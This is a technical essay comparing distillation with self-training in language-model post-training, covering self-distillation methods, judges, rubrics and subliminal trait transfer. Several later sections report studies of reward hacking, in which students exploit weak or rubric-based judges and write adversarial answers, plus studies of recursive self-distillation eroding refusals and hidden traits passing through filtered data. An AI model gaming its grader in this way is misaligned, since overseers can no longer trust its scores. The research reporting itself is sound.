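R1 learned to reason by searching, and so did gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI trained partly with reinforcement learning. A student distilled from either model gets the results of that search without repeating it. These experiments therefore compare learning from a teacher's earlier search with learning from the student's own.

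Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) came close to isolating this effect in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a copy trained with reinforcement learning on MATH problems, then fine-tuned the original on correct answers from one or the other. Its own answers raised its test accuracy from 62.6% to 63.4%, while the trained copy's answers raised it to 74.2%, close to the copy's own 74.8%. The teacher had the same size and pretraining as the student, so its advantage came from the search done during reinforcement learning. If the teacher had been an unrelated model, the same scores would have looked like evidence that distillation beats self-training.

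Most teachers are also larger than their students. R1-Zero and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model each made a little over five million attempts during reinforcement learning, but R1-Zero reached 77.9% on AIME 2024 and the smaller model reached 47.0%. The number of attempts can't explain that gap, but R1-Zero started from a much larger model with different pretraining, which probably made its attempts more useful. A student of R1 benefits from those attempts too, so its lead over a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning reflects the quality of the model its teacher started from as well as the effect of distillation.

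A teacher may also supply knowledge that the student's pretraining lacked. Kim and colleagues tried to separate this from reasoning style by fine-tuning the same small model on a stronger model's solutions, using only problems the student had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. Accuracy on a set of MATH problems rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size kept its lead, solving 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the base model.

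Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation expands what a model can solve only when it brings in new knowledge. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because DeepSeek's student trained on 800,000 examples and theirs on at most 30,000. The difference on AIME 2025 was only four problems out of 30. Their filter also doesn't cleanly separate knowledge from style, because a solution to a problem the student can already solve may still teach it something new.

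Most of these comparisons, like Thinking Machines Lab's figures, leave out the compute used for the teacher's search. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours to turn V3-Base into R1, not counting pretraining, and the 920 answers in Hu and colleagues' experiment depended on that work. For a developer who can download R1, distillation still takes less compute to approach R1's level. Guo and colleagues agree, but expect going further may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

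## When copying and searching give the same update

A developer can build a teacher from a score. A model that learns to copy this teacher gets the same first update as a model trained on the score directly with reinforcement learning. Comparisons between distillation and self-training assume that a training run uses one or the other, so they don't fit methods like this.

### Building a teacher from a score

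Reinforcement learning often balances a high reward r against staying close to the model's current distribution, π_old. For a single prompt, it looks for the distribution π that maximises

(average reward under π) − β · KL(π ∥ π_old)

A small β permits large changes and a large β discourages them. The best possible distribution is

π*(y) = π_old(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The discussion of reflection used this formula with the model's own likelihood as the reward, but it works for any reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, credit it to earlier papers, including one by Korbak and colleagues from 2022.

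The proof is short. Solving the formula for r(y) and putting the result into the objective turns the objective into

β log Z − β · KL(π ∥ π*)

Z depends on the old model and the reward but not on π, so changing π affects only the second term. The total is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as minimising the reverse KL between a student π and a teacher π*.

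In the five-answer example, let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and set β to 1. The formula multiplies the probability of each correct answer by e, about 2.72, and leaves the probabilities of the wrong answers unchanged. Dividing by the new total, 1.17, gives a teacher that assigns probability 0.512 to A, 0.256 to B, 0.209 to C and 0.023 to D. Its success rate is 0.23, compared with the base model's 0.10. The success rate would be 0.45 with β at 0.5 and above 0.999 with β at 0.1, which is almost the same as filtering out every wrong answer. As with filtering, C stays nine times as likely as D, and E stays negligible.

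Best-of-N selection with a pass-or-fail verifier produces the same kind of teacher. With four attempts, it multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 3.44 and that of every wrong answer by 0.73, as the formula does when β is about 0.64. Best-of-N distillation trains a model to match this distribution, so that one attempt succeeds as often as selection from N attempts did, which is 34% of the time in this case. Although the method is called distillation, its target comes entirely from the model's own attempts and a verifier.

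### The same first step

The policy gradient is the direction of change that raises the average reward fastest. For each answer's raw score, it equals

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

For C, that is 0.09 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.081. Distillation with forward KL instead changes each raw score in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, as in Hinton and colleagues' method. The table compares the two updates for the base model and the teacher π* with β = 1. It omits E.

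| Answer | Reward | Base model | Teacher π* | Policy gradient | Teacher minus base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.600 | 0.512 | −0.060 | −0.088 |
| B | 0 | 0.300 | 0.256 | −0.030 | −0.044 |
| C | 1 | 0.090 | 0.209 | +0.081 | +0.119 |
| D | 1 | 0.010 | 0.023 | +0.009 | +0.013 |

Before rounding, every number in the last column is 1.47 times the one beside it. So the two updates point in the same direction, and changing the learning rate would make them equal. With reverse KL, the ratio is 1/β for every answer, so the updates are identical when β is 1.

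*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for any model, with one prompt and a pass-or-fail reward, as Proposition 3.1. At the starting point, the policy-gradient update has the same direction as the updates from fine-tuning on samples from π* (forward KL) and from on-policy distillation towards π*. The forward-KL update is (exp(1/β) − 1) / Z times as large as the policy-gradient update, which in the example is 1.72 / 1.17, or 1.47.

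### Where the updates diverge

The forward KL ratio changes from prompt to prompt because Z depends on how often the model already succeeds. With β at 1, the ratio is 1.47 for a prompt that the model gets right 10% of the time and 0.67 for one that it gets right 90% of the time. Training on both prompts with forward KL therefore gives the harder one more than twice the relative weight it has under the policy gradient, so the two methods' combined updates point in different directions. Reverse KL avoids this because its ratio is 1/β for every prompt.

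Graded rewards also stop the forward KL update from matching the policy gradient. Suppose D still has a reward of 1 but C has a reward of only 0.5. With β at 1, the ratio between the two updates is 1.28 for A and B, 1.20 for C and 1.62 for D. With β at 0.1, the two updates move C's probability in opposite directions. The policy gradient raises it because C's reward of 0.5 is above the average of 0.055. The teacher gives 0.94 of its probability to D and only 0.057 to C, so copying it lowers C's probability from 0.09. Reverse KL still matches the policy gradient at both values of β.

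The match with the plain policy gradient lasts for only one step, whichever KL divergence the developer uses. After that, a fixed teacher moves the student only towards a success rate of 0.23, while the policy gradient keeps moving it towards 1. The developer can instead rebuild the teacher from the latest model after each round, which is expert iteration with a formula, rather than tree search, producing the teacher. If the student copies each new teacher perfectly, every round multiplies the odds of success by e, and the success rate goes from 0.10 to 0.23, 0.45, 0.69, 0.86 and 0.94.

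### Reading a teacher as a score

The formula also works in reverse. For any teacher π_T, copying it is the best response to the reward

r(y) = β · [log π_T(y) − log π_old(y)] + a constant

When β is 1 and the constant is zero, the rewards for the stronger teacher in the five-answer example equal the grades the student's answers received in on-policy distillation. Answers C and D are both correct, so a pass-or-fail verifier would score them equally, but D's reward (+3.91) is well above C's (+1.20). Distilling from this teacher therefore also trains the student to prefer D to C, which the verifier's scores would not do.

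Distillation is therefore always reinforcement learning for some reward, and the main question is whether that reward tracks correctness. In *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for single tokens. With the preceding text held fixed, reverse KL distillation is a policy gradient that rewards each token for being more likely under the teacher than under the student. They warn that an imperfect teacher can reinforce plausible tokens in an answer that is wrong overall. Their method keeps GRPO's pass-or-fail reward and uses the teacher only on attempts that score above the group's average.

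### Models that teach themselves

Three papers from January 2026 use the same model as student and teacher, much as Self-Distillation Zero does in its second phase. The teacher's prompt includes privileged information that the student doesn't see, such as a correct solution. Training is otherwise on-policy distillation.

Shenfeld and colleagues assume that a model that sees a good demonstration behaves approximately like π*, which would make this equivalent to reinforcement learning. They tested the assumption with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a task that requires choosing the correct call to a software tool. The model solved 42% of the examples unaided and 100% with the demonstration in its prompt. With the demonstration, its distribution also stayed closer to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. But a model that has just read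 the correct call should be able to produce it. High accuracy and a small divergence are necessary for the assumption to hold, but many distributions other than π* have both.

Shenfeld and colleagues used their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, to teach a model facts from articles about natural disasters in 2025, after its training data ended. The base model answered none of the questions about these disasters correctly. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs raised the share of fully correct answers to 80%, and self-distillation raised it to 89%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the figures were 80% and 98%. The model clearly gained new knowledge, but that knowledge came from the articles.

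On the skills tested, the advantage over the base model held for up to 128 attempts per problem, which the paper presents as evidence that training did more than sharpen the model. The method depends on how well the model uses examples in its prompt. In a test on science questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but better by four points at 7 billion parameters and seven points at 14 billion.

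Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, designed Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) for tasks in which a failed attempt produces more than a fail mark. If a program crashes, for example, the teacher's prompt includes the error message and the input that caused it. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, the prompt includes that attempt as a sample solution. The grade for each token is

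log π(token | problem, feedback, earlier tokens) − log π(token | problem, earlier tokens)

whereas GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same grade. In one example, the model wrote a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The strongest disagreement fell on the few tokens responsible for including n, although the feedback contained no corrected code.

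Error messages also provide a signal when every attempt fails, a case where GRPO learns nothing. Hübotter and colleagues applied SDPO to single programming questions so hard that the base model had less than a 3% chance of solving them in 64 attempts. SDPO found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. On LiveCodeBench v6, their main programming test, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers.

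In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used reference solutions to mathematics problems as the privileged information for their method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD). The table gives average accuracy on three competitions. "Best" is OPSD's highest score at any checkpoint in 100 steps, and GRPO's figure is its best in 500 steps.

| Model | Before | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
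|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

Only the smallest model improved much. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation, Robert and Qader (2026) point out that a competition such as AIME has thirty questions, so one changed answer moves a run's score by more than three points. Picking the best checkpoint inflates the figures further. They also note that OPSD generates far less text than GRPO but takes about twice as long per step at an equal budget, so its speed advantage comes from needing fewer steps.

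OPSD has no separate teacher model, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a more powerful language model wrote the reasoning in the reference solutions. If the student benefits from those solutions, the method is partly distillation from that model.

If the self-teacher resembles π*, the choice of KL divergence should hardly matter at first. But on AIME 2025, forward KL raised Qwen3-1.7B from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps, while reverse KL raised it to only 37.5%. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that forward KL worked best, although their theory favours reverse KL. Fifty steps is well past the point where the proof applies, so these results cast doubt on the assumption that the self-teacher resembles π* but don't refute it.

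### Tests on unseen problems

Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested SDPO on the same 131 programming problems, holding back only half of the test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues reproduced the method but trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. They ran each method four times, for 200 steps. The table gives the change in the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | SDPO, training problems with new test cases | SDPO, unseen problems | GRPO, unseen problems |
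|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The models trained with SDPO learned to solve the problems they practised, and their programs passed unseen test cases. But they did not get better at programming in general, and Olmo got much worse. Qwen3-14B's half-point loss is too small to mean much. Splitting the problems left only about 65 for training, which probably encouraged overfitting, but training with GRPO on the same 65 still improved results on new problems.

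The original comparison also stopped early. At about 80 steps, SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the training problems for all three models, consistent with the published result. GRPO overtook SDPO on both Qwen models after roughly 160 steps.

SDPO did better on science questions, where it raised accuracy on unseen questions of the kind used in training. Across four science subjects and tool use, average accuracy rose from 49.6% to 66.1% with SDPO and 67.0% with GRPO. But training on any one of the sciences with SDPO lowered accuracy in the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 percentage points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

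### Whether the teacher uses the solution

In OPSD, the teacher is given the reference solution and runs in Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. The student isn't given the solution and writes its training answers with thinking mode off. Adhinarta and colleagues varied these two differences separately. They removed the solution or replaced it with the solution to another problem, and they switched off the teacher's thinking mode. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen3-8B on three competitions, using the best checkpoint from each run.

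| Teacher's mode | Solution in the teacher's prompt | Student tested with thinking on | Student tested with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| Thinking on | for this problem | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| Thinking on | none | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| Thinking on | for another problem | 65.1 | 33.2 |
| Thinking off | for this problem | 64.6 | 19.5 |
| Thinking off | none | 64.5 | 20.4 |
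| Thinking off | for another problem | 64.9 | 19.1 |

With thinking on, all six versions gained about the same small amount. With thinking off, a student improved substantially only if its teacher had been thinking, and it improved most when the teacher was given no solution. OPSD had taught these students to reason at length with thinking off, which the model could already do with thinking on.

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, found the same thing with Qwen3-8B when thinking was turned off for both teacher and student. OPSD raised its AIME 2024 score from 28.5% to 45.0%, while a teacher that saw a worked solution to a different problem raised it to 55.8%. Some context did seem necessary in their experiments, since Qwen3-4B fell from 23.2% to 1.2% when the teacher's prompt had no example. Adhinarta and colleagues, who reported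 only the best checkpoint from each run, saw no such collapse. Neither group found that the teacher needs the solution to the problem the student is working on.

Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the updates directly by computing the GRPO gradient on held-out problems and measuring how closely each method's first update matched its direction, from −1 (opposite) to +1 (identical). On programming problems, SDPO scored −0.17, 0.01 and 0.06 for the three models, and GRPO scored 0.12, 0.07 and 0.42. On mathematics, all 24 versions of OPSD tested on Qwen3 models scored below zero. They conclude that the self-teacher does not approximate π*.

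That conclusion is probably right, but this test is weaker evidence for it than the experiments on unseen problems. The proof covers the policy gradient on the training prompt but not on new prompts, and the methods also clip or approximate the KL divergence. The measure also predicts the end result poorly. OPSD with a thinking teacher scored −0.16 on Qwen3-8B, yet it raised the average with thinking off from 19.3% to at least 33.1%.

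### Lost expressions of doubt

With a pass-or-fail reward, the ideal teacher π*, unlike a model with the solution in its prompt, makes all correct answers more likely by the same factor, so it doesn't prefer a short, confident solution to a long, hesitant one. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how the answers of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, to 100 problems of medium difficulty change when it can see the solution. Seeing the full solution raised its accuracy from 30% to 98% but cut the average answer from 13,054 tokens to 1,873. The number of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" fell from 182.5 per answer to 8.8.

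Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each kind:

| Training answers | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 92.2 |
| Correct, written without the solution | 51.0 | 90.9 |
| Correct, written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 65.5 |

Correct answers that the model wrote unaided are samples from the filtered distribution, and training on them changed little. Answers it wrote while seeing the solution were just as correct, but training on them reduced its AIME score by more than half. A model that can see the solution doesn't need to test ideas and abandon them. The student learns the same confident style, but then has to solve new problems without seeing the solution.

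On-policy self-distillation caused a similar drop. SDPO with full solutions lowered the model's AIME 2024 score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the reasoning from the solutions in the teacher's prompt made the drop smaller. Updating the teacher during training, even slowly, made it larger, because the student grew more confident and then became the next teacher.

To test whether the missing doubt contributed to the drop in accuracy, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on ten words that express uncertainty. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. The penalty applied to those words even in correct answers, so it may have disrupted the model's reasoning in other ways. Still, the result supports their explanation better than a correlation would.

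Their account also helps explain SDPO's good early results. When they trained Qwen3-8B on up to 128 mathematics problems, SDPO learned the training set quickly and cut answers to as little as an eighth of their length. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO on the training set. A model can stop expressing doubt and still learn a small set of problems that it sees repeatedly, and SDPO's original programming test used only 131 problems. SDPO made the model worse at unseen competition problems at every training set size.

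Unintended changes can also build up over repeated rounds. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found that a harmless extra remark in the teacher's prompt can gradually make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Neither a teacher nor a score

The hardest method to classify comes from Apple. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They changed the sampling temperature and excluded very unlikely tokens (truncation). They then removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They used no stronger model, gave the model no extra information, and didn't check whether the solutions worked.

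Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on LiveCodeBench v6 rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. On the hardest problems, its pass@5 rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. All six models tested improved on a single attempt, by 2.1 to 12.9 points. Changing the original model's temperature without training raised its score to at most 43.5%.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as when the code must repeat a variable's name. At a "fork", several tokens are reasonable because each begins a different approach. No single temperature suits both. Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 0.98 and twenty wrong ones have 0.001 each, while a fork offers two approaches with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the model gets through 100 locks without a mistake only 13% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 raises this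 to 99.8% but cuts the probability of the second approach from 20% to 6%. A temperature of 2 raises the second approach to 33% but lowers the probability of the right token at each lock to 61%.

Truncation removes most of the wrong tokens at a lock and keeps the reasonable ones at a fork. A model trained on truncated samples gives the wrong tokens less probability, so raising the temperature at test time adds variety at the forks without causing as many mistakes at the locks. Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct fit this account. Training concentrated the model's probability on the top few tokens, and raising the temperature then spread it more evenly among them.

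The correctness of the training text seems to matter little. In one run, Zhang and colleagues sampled the text at temperature 2 without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish partway through. The model trained on them still reached 48.1%.

It is less clear that the gain requires training. A student that copied its training samples perfectly would behave like the original model with the training settings applied first and the test settings second. The comparison without training applied only one set of settings, so sampling from the original model with both sets in sequence might recover some of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues also searched for good settings on LiveCodeBench v6 itself, so known test results may have influenced the method indirectly. This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because the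 same model also gained 8.5 points on an earlier set of problems. The settings may also explain why Lee and Liang found that Qwen3-4B got worse at programming after training on its own unfiltered solutions.

By the definitions used so far, the method is self-distillation, because the teacher is the same model under different sampling settings. It is also self-training, because those settings reweight the model's outputs. One combination of settings, which reached 49.7%, used a temperature of 2 and kept only the ten most likely tokens. If we read this teacher as a score, any token outside the top ten has a reward of minus infinity, and less likely tokens within the top ten get higher rewards. The score depends only on the model's own probabilities, not on whether a program works, so the improvement most likely comes from programming ability that the model already had. The largest gains were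 in pass@5, which allows too few attempts to test for expansion.

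## Loops in which a stronger model supplies a part

Apple's method used no other model, but most training loops borrow from one somewhere. According to Lambert, developers now use other models' text throughout post-training: to write prompts, answer them, compare the answers and check them. A training run can therefore be self-training in one respect and distillation in another. A stronger model can supply any of five parts of a self-training loop:

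- some of the text in the model's pretraining
- worked examples that prepare the model for the loop (a warm start)
- the problems it practises on
- hints about its attempts
- the judge that scores its answers

These parts carry very different amounts of information. With the 50,304-token vocabulary of the small Pythia models, one sampled token carries at most log₂ 50,304, or about 15.6 bits. A worked example of 1,000 tokens carries at most about 15,600 bits, and in practice far fewer, because most tokens are easy to predict. A teacher that shares its full token probabilities supplies 50,304 numbers at every position. A judge that passes or fails an answer supplies at most one bit for the whole answer.

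### Pretraining text

Text from other models can enter a model's training before any loop starts, as it did through the web pages in DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data. One way to test how much a loop depends on pretraining is to use a reward that carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were for correct answers. They argue that GRPO's limit on the size of each update favours whatever the model already does often. This model often reasons by writing code without running it, and random rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. The same training often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

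Others suspect that the model had memorised the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and notes that the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given 60% of each problem's text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used freshly generated calculations, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that researchers had found contamination only in test sets such as MATH-500. However, memorised test answers would inflate a test score. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) proposes instead that a model can be strong enough at a task to show the effect without having seen the test.

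In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints saved during OLMo 2's pretraining on newly generated arithmetic problems, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Early checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards, and later ones improved only with correct rewards until mid-training, the stage in which the developers switch to a curated mix of high-quality and task-focused text. With checkpoints saved after that switch, some runs with random rewards also improved a lot.

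Mao and colleagues then trained two checkpoints on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. The earlier checkpoint came from the end of ordinary pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, and the later one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. When both trained on answers written by the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. The best run overall reached 80%, but its group of runs gained only 4.5 points on average. Picking the best of 16 runs by test score also adds up to four bits of information about correct answers, so the averages are the fairer measure.

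Even judged by the averages, a small amount of well-chosen text made a large difference to what a later loop could achieve. If a stronger model wrote such text, part of the gain from a loop that looks like pure self-training would come from distillation. The experiment can't measure how much, because mid-training changed the whole mix of text at once.

### Worked examples

A student copies every token of a worked example, so it can pick up the teacher's method as well as the answer. In *Agentic-R1*, Du, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter student two teachers: DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in words, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which can run code. They first fine-tuned the student on about 2,600 examples made from the teachers' solutions. Many of these examples switch from one approach to the other.

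Du and colleagues call the second stage self-distillation, but teachers still wrote part of the training text. The student attempted each problem 16 times, and some of its attempts went into a new training set. A teacher added a verification to each of these that was right and a corrected solution to each that was wrong. The student's average on five sets of mathematics problems was 63.1% at the start, 62.8% after the first stage and 67.4% after the second. It is unclear how much the student would have gained from its own attempts alone, because the reported ablation covers only the first stage.

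### Problems

A problem gives the student something to practise without showing how to solve it. The choice of problem can still matter a great deal. Yuan and colleagues' model, for example, learned to combine functions only after training on problems that required it.

In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2-27B write new problems by altering 7,500 from MATH. The student, Gemma-2-9B, attempted each new problem 16 times. The researchers kept a problem if between 2 and 14 of the attempts matched the larger model's answer, then fine-tuned the student on its own matching solutions. The student's score on MATH rose from 38% to 47%.

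The student, a 9-billion-parameter model, improved more when a larger model wrote its problems. It gained about 5 points with problems from a 2-billion-parameter model, 7.5 with its own, and 9 with those from a 27-billion-parameter model. It therefore got about five sixths of the largest gain without a stronger model.

The writer also supplied the answers used to check the student's work, so a larger writer may have helped by producing better problems, more accurate answers, or both. Havrilla and colleagues compared the writer's answers with those of a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that the two agreed less often on problems that were harder for the student. Training on harder problems still helped, so the training worked despite a fair number of wrong answers in the answer key.

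### Hints

A hint responds to something the student has already written. Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2.5 with hints, starting from the open model Kimi K2.5. As Lambert describes it, a judge checks the model's attempts for bugs from a list of common ones and inserts a hint where it finds a bug. The hint then serves as privileged information for self-distillation.

A 20-token hint carries at most 312 bits with a vocabulary of Pythia's size, but it can change the teacher's probabilities for every later token. Most of the information in those probabilities comes from the model itself. The hint's content may even be irrelevant, since Adhinarta and colleagues' self-teacher worked about as well when it was given the solution to a different problem. To show that a judge's hints pass on the judge's knowledge, a developer would need to run the same control, using hints written for other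 attempts.

### Judges and rubrics

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model scores an answer or picks the better of two. Laboratories other than Anthropic have reportedly used Claude as the judge. Lambert estimates that a comparison costs $1 to $10 or more when a human makes it and less than a cent when an AI does.

For open-ended tasks, developers often give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one particular prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model writes the rubric from the question and a reference answer. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall and gives it a weight. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes the usual scoring rule, in which the judge answers true or false for each criterion and a "true" earns its weight w. Added up, the reward is

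r(x, y) = Σ w_c · [1 if the judge accepts criterion c, otherwise 0]

Ten verdicts carry at most ten bits. If the verdicts are weighted equally, their total can take only 11 values, so the student receives at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. A teacher can also give a more detailed grade than a verdict without writing any text. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) considers as one reward the average likelihood that the teacher assigns to the tokens of the student's reasoning. This reward uses the same kind of information as on-policy distillation but reduces it to one number per answer.

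With a good rubric, the judge may need little knowledge of its own. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge gets the rubric and the source passage, while the student gets only the question. *QUBRIC* (2026) kept the rubrics fixed and changed the judge. A 32-billion-parameter judge, a 235-billion-parameter one and Claude Sonnet produced students of comparable quality, although the evaluation relied on another Sonnet model. If most of the knowledge is in the rubric, a loop whose rubric came from a stronger model still depends on that model, even when the judge is weaker.

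### Whether a student can surpass its judge

A student can surpass its judge in principle. In the five-answer example, filtering with a judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones raised accuracy from 0.10 to 0.31. If the judge's mistakes are random, each further round of filtering and retraining also multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four, so accuracy rises to 0.64, 0.88 and then 0.97. By the third round, the student is right 88% of the time, compared with 80% for the judge's verdicts.

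Now suppose the judge is right about B, C, D and E but always accepts A, a wrong answer. The first round raises accuracy to 0.14, and later rounds change nothing because the judge accepts every remaining answer. How accurate the student can become therefore depends more on whether the judge's mistakes follow a pattern than on how many it makes.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that models learn to exploit such patterns during training. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with judges that saw the problem and solution but no answer key. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter student's results on 200 held-out problems before training and after 150 steps.

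| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Answer key | 61% → 65% | – |

The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. This judge accepted wrong solutions least often, but the student trained with it still didn't improve. The runs were short, and even the answer key produced no detectable gain for a student with 0.5 billion parameters, so larger students might do better with a judge.

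Judges for open-ended tasks have similar weaknesses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with one judge and tested them with a panel of three frontier judges. Training with weak judges produced large gains that the panel did not confirm, and stronger judges reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Even strong judges using a rubric preferred some answers that judges without a rubric rated worse overall. The answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

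A high score from a stronger judge doesn't prove that a student has improved. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), students trained by judges that reason before scoring did well with a "gold-standard" judge by writing adversarial answers, which also earned high scores on the benchmark Arena-Hard. The training judges worked well only if they had learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning, so this loop included distilling the gold-standard judge into the training judges.

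### What a student learns from verdicts

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) measures how much of a grader's knowledge carries over to a student's answers on questions outside the training set. In 814 runs, models of 7 and 8 billion parameters were trained to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. On new questions, students whose graders knew the answers corrected only about one more answer in a hundred than a student rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own earlier samples. Yue and Vance explain that rewards can only reinforce answers the student already gives, and that the grader isn't available when the student answers new questions.

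Mistaken verdicts about a whole category had a much larger effect. The training set included twelve capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of these answers, and after training the model refused to name 98% of the other capitals of former states that it had been able to name, including Yugoslavia's. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model named 94% of the refused capitals correctly, so training had not erased this knowledge.

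Yue and Vance also set the twelve verdicts by hand and left everything else unchanged. With a grader as lenient overall as the answer key, the model refused to answer for 5% of the unseen capitals when all twelve answers passed and 90% when all twelve failed. Twelve pass/fail verdicts carry at most 12 bits, so the amount of information in a signal is a poor guide to how much it changes a model's behaviour.

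### Traits in filtered text

Developers often filter a teacher's text for correctness and subject matter, but the text can still carry traits unrelated to either. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a teacher prompted to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on them came to prefer owls too. The preference passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

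The theoretical explanation depends on the shared starting point. Suppose training changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on any set of prompts then change by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each parameter. A student with the same starting parameters that takes one small step towards those outputs, using squared error, moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is

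Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so copying the teacher on any subject never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it partly towards it.

Follow-up studies differ on how far the effect extends. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a shared base isn't necessary but helps a great deal. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among those students. When the models differed in both initial parameters and pretraining data order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

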